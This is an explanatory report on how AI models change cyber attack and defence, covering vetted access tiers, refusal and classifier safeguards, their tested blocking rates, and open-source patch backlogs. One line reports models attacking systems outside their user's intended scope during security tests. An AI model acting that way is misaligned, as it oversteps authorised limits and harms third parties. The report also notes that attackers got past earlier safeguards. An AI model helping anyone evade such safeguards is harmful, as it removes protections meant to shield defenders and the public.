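Attacker uplift is how much more harm attackers can do with an AI system than with the means they already had, including other AI models. If criminals who can't get Mythos 5 can download a model that is about as good, withholding Mythos 5 prevents very little harm, however capable it is.

The same model also helps some attackers more than others. The invented numbers below show how many clinics three attackers could break into in a month:

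| Attacker | With existing means | With a strong unrestricted model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Criminal group | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| State hacking unit | 40 | 44 | 4 |

The novice gains an ability they never had, but the clinics lose more to the criminal group. If there are a hundred novices for every such group, the novices become the bigger problem, with 200 extra break-ins. The state unit already employs people who can build exploits, so the model mostly saves it time. (A count of break-ins also understates a state's uplift if it wants only one well-defended target.)

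There is little evidence about how much AI helps attackers in practice. The March study of online crime communities found that only people who were already skilled used AI coding tools effectively, so novices may have gained less than in this example. But that could change as the tools improve. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes attackers moving from asking chatbots for advice to handing AI agents whole stages of an operation. Attackers don't need to understand as much when an agent does the work, which should help novices most.

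Novices also depend most on AI companies' services. A criminal group can rent computers and run a downloadable model, and a state can do that or train its own.

### The limits in force in late 2026

The simplest limit is to keep a model from the public. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to only a handful of approved customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that a week earlier, Google had offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to vetted defenders.

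Companies train the models that anyone can use to refuse some requests, and a separate program called a classifier can stop a conversation that looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". They block some honest work too, because an honest request often looks the same as an attacker's. For example, the maker of the clinics' booking system and a blackmailer might both ask a model whether the system checks whose records a visitor is requesting.

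Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. The company checks who the users are and then loosens the blocks for them:

| Company | For defensive work | For simulated attacks and exploit building |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Red Team Access, or Specialized Access for systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue, with general-purpose models | Daybreak Red, with models trained for security work |
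| Google | Fairwind Program | Fairwind Program, for authorised simulations |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the most detailed rules. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters must prove their identity and can get only Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations, with up to 75 users each. The organisations must undergo background checks and provide evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level.

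OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google runs background checks on applicants and forbids partners from sharing or selling their access.

Vetting checks the user but not the model's behaviour, and the break-ins during security tests showed that a model can attack systems its user never meant it to touch. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the new model to stay within the scope researchers set.

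### Withholding permission or withholding ability

Some restricted models can do little that the public version can't. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access on the same published flaw. The public GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live system, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it successfully on a test machine.

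OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, the public model. Even after an update in June, it scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5 (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). The public model therefore already had most of the ability, and keeping it from attackers depended on blocking their requests.

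GPT-6 Cyber is different because OpenAI also trained it for greater skill. Shao reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers may also have used more effort or computing power this time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that an attacker without GPT-6 Cyber lacks a useful tool.

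### How well do the blocks work?

In October, Anthropic published a test of its access levels, using Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. The Hacker News gives the results:

| Access level | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | not stated |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model also completed 34 tasks with no safeguards at all, so the safeguards did not hinder approved red teams in this test. Members of the public got no help. The result for Defense Access is also reassuring, because individuals can get this level within days, and a dishonest person who did so would still find most of these attack tasks blocked.

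The sample is small, though. If the blocks missed 5% of such tasks, they would still stop all 50 in a test about 8% of the time. A bigger weakness is that the published results don't show whether anyone was trying to defeat the blocks, as a real attacker would. They also leave out how often the blocks stop legitimate work, though Anthropic warns that even approved users may be refused help with work their access level allows.

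Attackers have got past earlier safeguards. The misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September involved models open to ordinary customers, and exploit_agent ran partly on leading commercial models. The cases Anthropic reported ended before it published the October test, so its current safeguards may be better than those the attackers faced.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

None of these limits applies to a model that people can download and run on their own machines, because nobody checks who they are or what they ask it to do.

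The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in the newest independent tests. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5's release in June. In July, the institute had also estimated a gap of about five months for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was shorter than the gap in 2025.

Two models are not much to base a trend on, and the gap may be longer for building exploits, where restricted models have had their clearest lead. Still, Anthropic's forecast was slightly too long. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it warned that models like Mythos Preview could be widely available, including to malicious actors, within six to 12 months (reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*). Five months later, anyone could download a model that matched the newer Mythos 5.

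Restricting access to a model holds attackers back only until they can get a comparable one. Between June and November, organisations with Mythos 5 could search their software for flaws while most attackers had weaker tools. Since then, restricting Mythos 5 has done little to stop an attacker who can run Kimi. Novices may be held back for longer, because running a large model requires expensive hardware or a company willing to host it.

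The delay starts again with each stronger model. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are both ahead of what was available in June, and attackers may have to wait until spring 2027 for a downloadable equivalent. Restrictions could therefore keep many attackers several months behind for years, but they can't keep any one ability from them for much longer than that several-month gap. If the gap shrank to one month, defenders would barely have time to scan their code, let alone repair it.

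### What happened as access widened in 2026

Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws was unusual for only a few weeks. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards, and tests suggested that it was nearly as good at both tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. This version passes some high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* helps reconcile the two announcements, because it says the difficulty is making safeguards both strong and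 precise. Safeguards can be strong but imprecise if they also block a lot of harmless work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

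In August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). By November a version of Astra was its main general-purpose model. Access for defenders kept growing. Anthropic let companies on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), and in October it extended vetted access to Mythos 5.1.

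Public data show no clear jump in exploitation after any of these releases. VulnCheck's main study ends in June. Google's count of zero-days jumped in August, after the summer's releases, but a single month is weak evidence, since VulnCheck's count also spiked in June 2025, before any of these models existed.

Even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to interpret, because the number of published flaws was also growing and evidence of attacks often appears months later. Attackers also didn't gain access to AI models on a single date. They were already using older public models, and the new ones were released in stages with different restrictions.

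The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose attackers exploited 16 flaws a month before a model's release and 20 a month afterwards. The model added four if the number would otherwise have stayed at 16. It added none if extra published flaws would have raised the number to 20 anyway, and eight if better patching would have cut it to 12. Likewise, exploitation could rise after a company restricts a model even if the restriction is working.

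The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June comes closest to an experiment on limiting access, since access ended and then returned. But it lasted only 19 days. At the average rate in Google's data for 2026, attackers would start exploiting about 11 flaws in that time, and chance alone could easily change that number to six or 16, so it would be hard to tell whether the withdrawal had an effect. Attackers could also have switched to another company's model.

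A controlled trial would measure more directly how much a model helps attackers. Researchers could recruit people with similar skills, randomly give half of them access to the restricted model, and compare how far each group gets into a test network. Repeating the trial with novices and professionals would show who gains most. Giving the second group a downloadable model would show what restricting access to the first model still prevents.

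### The argument over restricting access

Supporters of access limits want defenders to have the best models before attackers do. Anthropic warned in May that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software cheaply. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) said it was limiting access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to give frontline defenders a head start. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and close accounts, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

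The argument that access limits hold attackers back is stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws, which public models already do fairly well. The access levels roughly follow this distinction. Defenders can get help checking flaws fairly easily, but they need much more vetting to get help developing exploits.

Access limits also shut out many honest defenders. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that most organisations could not use the model and that Google had not published its selection criteria. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Even Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was promised access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Axios also points out that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools to compete.

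The company that makes the clinics' booking system might have four programmers and no security team. It could apply for Defense Access, but probably not for anything higher. A criminal who wants to attack its customers needs only one capable model from any source. Once a downloadable model catches up, the company may face more obstacles than the criminal, although it can download the same model.

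AI companies are funding defenders as well as widening access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. This should help organisations that couldn't afford the models. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources. If the booking system's four programmers already have more confirmed flaws than they can repair, a stronger model will mostly add to their backlog.

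## Are the flaws being fixed in time?

Companies that use AI to search their own code are fixing many flaws quickly. Open-source projects are falling behind, and many organisations take weeks to install available patches.

These delays form two backlogs, one of flaws waiting for the software's maker to write a patch and one of finished patches waiting for users to install them. Suppose the maker of the clinics' booking system takes two weeks to add the missing check, and a clinic takes another six weeks to install the new version. The clinic's records are exposed for eight weeks, and the last six are usually more dangerous because attackers can study the patch by then.

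### Flaws waiting for a patch

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allows them. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Maintainers also already had too much to do, and Anthropic's reports were adding to their work.

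Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. That average is probably too low because it excludes the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished.

Anthropic's later counts cover flaws of every severity. They come from its dashboard and from its ledger of individual findings, which disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed:

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
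|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | not stated |
| Early September | not stated | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

According to the dashboard, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Six or seven more flaws were reported for each new patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

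This calculation somewhat overstates the backlog, because maintainers will never patch some of the reported flaws. No outside firm had reviewed 3,225 of the 5,087, so some may be false alarms, and others are real bugs that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix. Still, the first of Anthropic's reasons no longer explains much of the delay for its early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by May, more than 900 of those reports would have gone unpatched for over five months.

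VulnCheck is much harsher. It compares the 217 fixes in the ledger with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". It also notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months after its September review. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven of its findings.

The ledger also seems to undercount fixes. Over roughly the same two months, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. Garrity had already noticed the mismatch in September and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. Anthropic does not explain it, but one possible reason is that the company waits until a finding's disclosure window closes before it publishes most of the details, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity's own count of 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests that the ledger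 is incomplete, since a published CVE usually comes with a fix. (His list is not limited to the open-source scans, so the two numbers don't cover quite the same flaws.)

VulnCheck has a better argument about the findings Anthropic hasn't yet reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Maintainers can't start work on patches for these bugs until they receive the reports.

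### Why companies fix their own code faster

Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws it found while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as the dashboard shows patched in open-source projects by November. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

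A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an employee to fix it the same day. It doesn't have to convince an outside maintainer with a report or wait for a volunteer to have time. If the software runs only on the company's own servers, the company can also install the patch as soon as it is ready, which removes the second backlog of patches waiting to be installed.

These numbers don't show what share of the known flaws the companies fixed. Anthropic did not say how many flaws Claude Security found in those three weeks, or how serious they were. "Security issues" may also include weak settings as well as software flaws. The comparison is still good evidence that AI can speed up repairs when the same organisation controls the search, the code and the staff.

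### What a report costs a small project

A single report can involve a lot of work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's lead developer, describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers who were receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing a report could take from a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer. If the flaw was real, they also had to work out what triggered it, agree on a severity and write a patch.

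On 5 November, curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email, about three months' worth at that rate. By 18 November, Stenberg and his colleagues had given an initial verdict on every report, and only 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. A small team can get through a large batch quickly, but Stenberg doubts that curl can keep up that pace.

AI has made part of the work easier, because reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive, so they take longer to read.

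Some people have advised Stenberg to ignore any report that AI had a part in. He answers that the reports are typically correct, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*). Some of curl's developers also sell support to customers who pay for secure releases. The project can't simply refuse to give minor vulnerabilities a CVE either, because the finder can appeal and get one from somebody else.

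Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low and medium flaws in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Only high and critical flaws stay private until there is a fix. More than 90% of the reports in recent years turned out to be below high severity, so the change affects nearly everything the team receives. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess the reports and check the patches. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but says the maintainers are overloaded and "must act to survive".

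The security company AISLE has put less strain on curl's maintainers, although it found more flaws in curl than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities and describes the experience as entirely positive. AISLE's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. How much a report burdens maintainers seems to depend a good deal on whether the finder stays to help.

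Anthropic does some of this too. In its disclosure policy, it promises to include a candidate patch when it has one, to offer help with the final version, and to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It has also set aside credits for open-source security, but these pay for the use of AI models, not for the time that many maintainers lack.

### Who checks the OSS Scanner's findings?

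By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 unconfirmed findings from open-source projects and had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says human validation had become the bottleneck. On 8 October, the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that skips the review.

Maintainers of established, widely used open-source projects can apply to join Anthropic's free scanning programme. Anthropic periodically scans their code with its strongest models and emails them reports that nobody at Anthropic has checked. The maintainers decide which flaws are real and how serious they are. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that they can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports or leave the programme. Unchecked reports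 have no 90-day deadline.

Anthropic asked professional testers to assess 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated another finding or a known issue, and one was wrong. Curl's team accepted only five of the scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible because the scanner had rated 44 of those reports low, and maintainers apply stricter standards than outside testers.

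Maintainers disagree. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, considers Anthropic's reports, including the unchecked ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem, but that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. The criticism is fair, although joining is voluntary. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that the service is for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The service can therefore help a well-staffed project learn of a flaw sooner, but it offers little to a project whose only maintainer is months behind.

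### Shorter deadlines for makers

In November Anthropic decided to give software makers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, but not to unchecked findings such as those from OSS Scanner. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before it publishes the full technical details.

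Anthropic has not published some serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline. It is giving the affected projects another 30 days and will then put the reports on its dashboard.

Anthropic argues that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for months. Now that several models can find the same flaw, an attacker may discover it while the maker is still working on a patch. Models can also help write the patch, so makers should need less time.

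The first part of the argument is convincing in principle, but Anthropic publishes no figure for how often other people rediscover the flaws it finds, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is better than 60. Whether the second part holds depends on the maintainer. Maintainers who patched serious flaws in two weeks could meet the new deadline, but by 2 November, maintainers had not responded to more than 1,400 of the 5,087 reports. If a deadline passes with no patch, publishing the flaw warns users, who may be able to switch off the affected feature, but it also gives attackers the details.

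Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It will agree on longer timelines for flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. If a maintainer doesn't reply, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

### Patches waiting for users

The dashboard's count of patches does not show how many people have installed them. Patches for an open-source library often need an extra step. If the booking system uses curl to send data to a laboratory, its maker has to include curl's patch in a new version before the clinics can install it.

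Verizon's 2026 breach report measured how well organisations fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, the report found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days. The median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed. If so, the typical delay was longer, since most were not fully fixed.

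"Fully" is a strict standard, since a hospital that updates 99 of its 100 vulnerable machines has not fully fixed the flaw. The hospital is much safer than before, but an attacker may need only the machine it missed. These flaws also have the strongest case for quick action, so organisations probably take longer to fix others.

Taking 43 days to patch is slow compared with how soon recent attacks began. Attackers began exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and the large PaperCut campaign began four days after the flaws became public. An organisation that took 43 days to patch either product would have been exposed to these attacks for more than five weeks.

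Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the surge in patches. Since then, Oracle and Microsoft have released record updates, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A larger update doesn't always take longer to install, because one download can fix hundreds of flaws. But staff may have to test whether it breaks anything, and a clinic may have to take its booking system offline to install it. If AI helps software makers write patches faster than users can install them, the backlog of uninstalled patches will grow even as the backlog of flaws without patches shrinks.

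For this reason, Anthropic's advice in May included measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second login check and detailed logs. It also urged vendors to make updates as easy as possible to install.

### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and let them put off the rest. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 replaces two older sets of rules, one of which set deadlines by severity score. Agencies now consider four factors:

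- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control

CyberScoop reports that if all four point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already got in. That check matters because a patch does not remove an intruder. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next system upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. Before the directive, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to fix a flaw that attackers were using. An agency that can't patch in time can switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet.

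The directive fits the evidence that severity scores alone predict attacks poorly. It also makes the short deadline more realistic by applying it to very few flaws. Paubox reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

However, a flaw normally gets the three-day deadline only after somebody has seen attackers use it. For example, developers released patches for the PHP flaws on 21 October. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaws and that agencies had until Thursday, eight days after the patches came out, to install them. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. Eight days is far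 better than 43, but an agency that waited for CISA's order would still have been open to the first attackers.

Agencies have until 7 December to meet the new timelines, so there are no results yet. The directive also binds only civilian federal agencies. CISA encourages everyone else to follow its priorities, but a clinic with no security staff may not know they exist.

Defenders also need accurate records to decide what to patch first, and the growing number of flaws makes these records harder to maintain. There were more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, according to a CISA paper on the CVE programme that Greig describes. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database now study only some of them in detail. This is sensible if they concentrate on flaws that attackers are likely to use. But an organisation that acts only after the database has scored a flaw's severity could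 wait a long time if the analysts have put that flaw aside.

### Can AI write the patches?

AI models can write useful patches, but there are no good public figures for how often they work. Stenberg found some of the patches in curl's November batch almost exactly right. More often, a person had to study a long report and write the fix, and one suggested change would have made curl less safe.

A good patch has to fix the flaw without breaking anything people rely on. Suppose a model repairs the booking system so that only the patient who made an appointment can open it. This blocks the stranger, but it also blocks the receptionist and the doctor. Someone who knows how clinics work would notice the problem immediately, but an automatic test that checks only for the original flaw would pass the patch.

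Patches can also add new flaws. The Hacker News cites the security company Veracode, which found that AI introduced a security weakness in about 44% of code-writing tasks. This is a reason to review AI-written code carefully, but it isn't the failure rate for patches, because writing a new program involves many more decisions than changing three lines to fix a known flaw. Veracode sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if people worry about this.

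AI can also help check patches. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers use AI to look for gaps in them and for similar mistakes elsewhere. He handles minor flaws in public partly to get this scrutiny before a release instead of after it. For now, the most reliable approach is probably to have a model draft the patch and someone who knows the program review it. This saves maintainers some time but still requires skilled reviewers, who are in short supply.

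### Proving that code has no flaws of a certain kind

Machine-checked proofs could reduce the number of flaws that need patches. A programmer or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that the software has a specified property, such as never reading outside its own memory, and a computer checks each step. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

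Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 years of expert labour. Language models could reduce that labour by writing the proofs. While doing so, a model may find a bug that makes the property being proved false. Someone must then patch the bug before the model can finish the proof.

Proofs avoid one of the main problems with AI-written patches. A maintainer doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the computer rejects a proof with a faulty step. But the maintainer still has to check that the proof establishes the right property, and note the conditions under which it holds. For example, a proof might rule out memory-error crashes in a library only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a certain size. The library could still have a flaw that a larger input would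 trigger.

Memory errors suit this approach because they are defined in nearly the same way in every program. The booking flaw is harder because a proof could guarantee that patients see only their own appointments only if someone had stated that rule, including the exceptions for doctors and receptionists. The programmer who forgot to check whose records a visitor was requesting might well have forgotten the rule too.

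## How can the gain from fixing flaws be weighed against the help to attackers?

Publishing a flaw prevents harm if attackers would otherwise have found it, and causes harm if it leads to attacks on unpatched systems. AI makes both outcomes more likely. Whether publication still does more good than harm depends largely on how fast users install patches.

### A rule for publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. She can report it, so that the maker publishes a patch, or she can say nothing. Publication is the better choice when

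(chance that attackers find the flaw anyway × harm if they find it first)

is greater than

(chance of attack after publication × harm to unpatched systems).

The first product is the harm that publication prevents. Each attack usually does a lot of harm, because nobody has a patch for a zero-day. The first product also includes harm from attacks that continue after the maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. The second product is the harm that publication causes by showing attackers where to look.

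Here is an example with invented numbers. A thousand clinics use the booking system with the missing check. If the researcher says nothing, there is a 20% chance that attackers will find the flaw themselves and steal records from 300 clinics, for an average of 60 clinics. If she reports it, there is a 50% chance that attackers will study the patch and steal records from 80 clinics that haven't installed it, for an average of 40. Reporting the flaw therefore spares 20 clinics on average.

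AI can change every number in this calculation except the total number of clinics:

| Situation | Expected thefts if she says nothing | Expected thefts if she publishes | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% × 300 = 60 | 50% × 80 = 40 | 20 fewer |
| AI helps attackers find flaws | 40% × 300 = 120 | 50% × 80 = 40 | 80 fewer |
| AI also helps attackers study patches | 40% × 300 = 120 | 90% × 160 = 144 | 24 more |
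| Clinics also patch faster | 40% × 300 = 120 | 90% × 60 = 54 | 66 fewer |

When AI helps attackers study patches, they are more likely to build an exploit, and they finish it while more clinics are unpatched. In this example, that is enough to make publication harmful, but faster patching makes it helpful again. Faster patching would also slightly reduce the 300 thefts, since some of them happen after a patch exists. If attackers gain more from studying patches than from looking for new flaws, as Google's researchers have suggested, slow patching is the main reason publication could be a mistake.

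The gain and the harm are easier to weigh in some cases. If attackers are already using a flaw, nobody has to estimate the chance that they will find it, and users need the patch as soon as possible. If the software runs only on the maker's own servers, the maker can patch them all before publishing the flaw, which leaves no unpatched systems to attack.

The rule can exaggerate both the benefit and the harm when attackers have other ways in. A gang that can no longer use one flaw may steal the same clinic's records with a bought password, in which case the fix wouldn't have prevented the theft. A gang that learns of a flaw from a new patch may attack clinics it would have robbed anyway.

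### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Researchers were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a stricter version of the rule and found little evidence that publication was worthwhile. He split the harm in two. Private harm is the damage done while only a small group of attackers knows about the flaw, and public harm is the damage done after everyone knows. If a researcher finds the flaw first, only the public harm occurs. If attackers find it first, both occur. Publication therefore reduces harm only if

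chance of rediscovery × (private harm + public harm) > public harm.

Disclosing a flaw so it can be fixed reduces total harm only if attackers are likely enough to rediscover it. If private harm, from attacks before disclosure, equals public harm, from attacks after it, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 50%. If private harm is nine times as large, a chance above 10% is enough. Rescorla thought private harm was probably smaller, because attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to get caught, while users take months to install a patch. The PaperCut attacks of 2026 partly fit this view, because the campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began only after disclosure.

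To estimate the chance of rediscovery, Rescorla asked whether programs run out of flaws. Somebody else will probably find any given flaw before long if the supply is limited and being used up, but rarely if it is practically endless. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear decline in the rate at which people found flaws. He also sorted 1,391 flaws by age. Even on the reading most favourable to flaw-hunting, finders needed about two and a half years to discover half of them, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

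Rescorla then considered what would follow if attackers eventually found every flaw. Economists usually count harm as 3% to 12% less bad for each year it is delayed. Since publication brings some of the harm forward, he calculated that publication would be worthwhile only if a flaw did 12% to 52% more harm when attackers discovered it than when a researcher did, and he doubted that it would. That doubt is the weakest part of his case today, because 52% is not a large difference if attackers can use a zero-day against thousands of organisations before anyone notices.

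Rescorla's estimate also assumed that people find flaws in random order. In an email discussion of the paper, the programmer Damien Miller objected that honest researchers and attackers probably search in similar ways and are drawn to similar bugs. Rescorla (2004) agreed that this was possible. If Miller was right, researchers remove the flaws that attackers were about to find, and their work is worth more than the slow decline suggests.

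Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and used its complete record of code changes to work out when each flaw had entered the program. Over seven and a half years people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been there from the start. Reports of these oldest flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the oldest flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

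The two results are closer than they look. Half of the oldest flaws found in OpenBSD had survived for at least 2.6 years, about the same as in Rescorla's most favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked so hard on security. If flaws hadn't become scarcer there, they probably weren't becoming scarcer anywhere, but a decline in OpenBSD doesn't show that neglected software improves too. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how many people were searching for flaws, and reports would also fall if people lost interest.

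A follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Old code can therefore become more secure for decades while each release adds new flaws.

AI searches so much faster that researchers could learn within months whether flaws run out. Anthropic could scan a program repeatedly with the same model and budget, while its maintainers change nothing except to fix the flaws each scan finds. If each scan found fewer real flaws than the last, the number that model could still find would be shrinking. A stronger model might still find more. Curl, for example, fixed 18 flaws in one release after Mythos Preview's scan had found only one.

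### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Ozment measured rediscovery directly in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, by checking whom Microsoft had credited for reporting flaws between 2002 and 2004. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had been reported independently by at least two people. The true rate is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone, and people have little reason to report a flaw once its patch is out.

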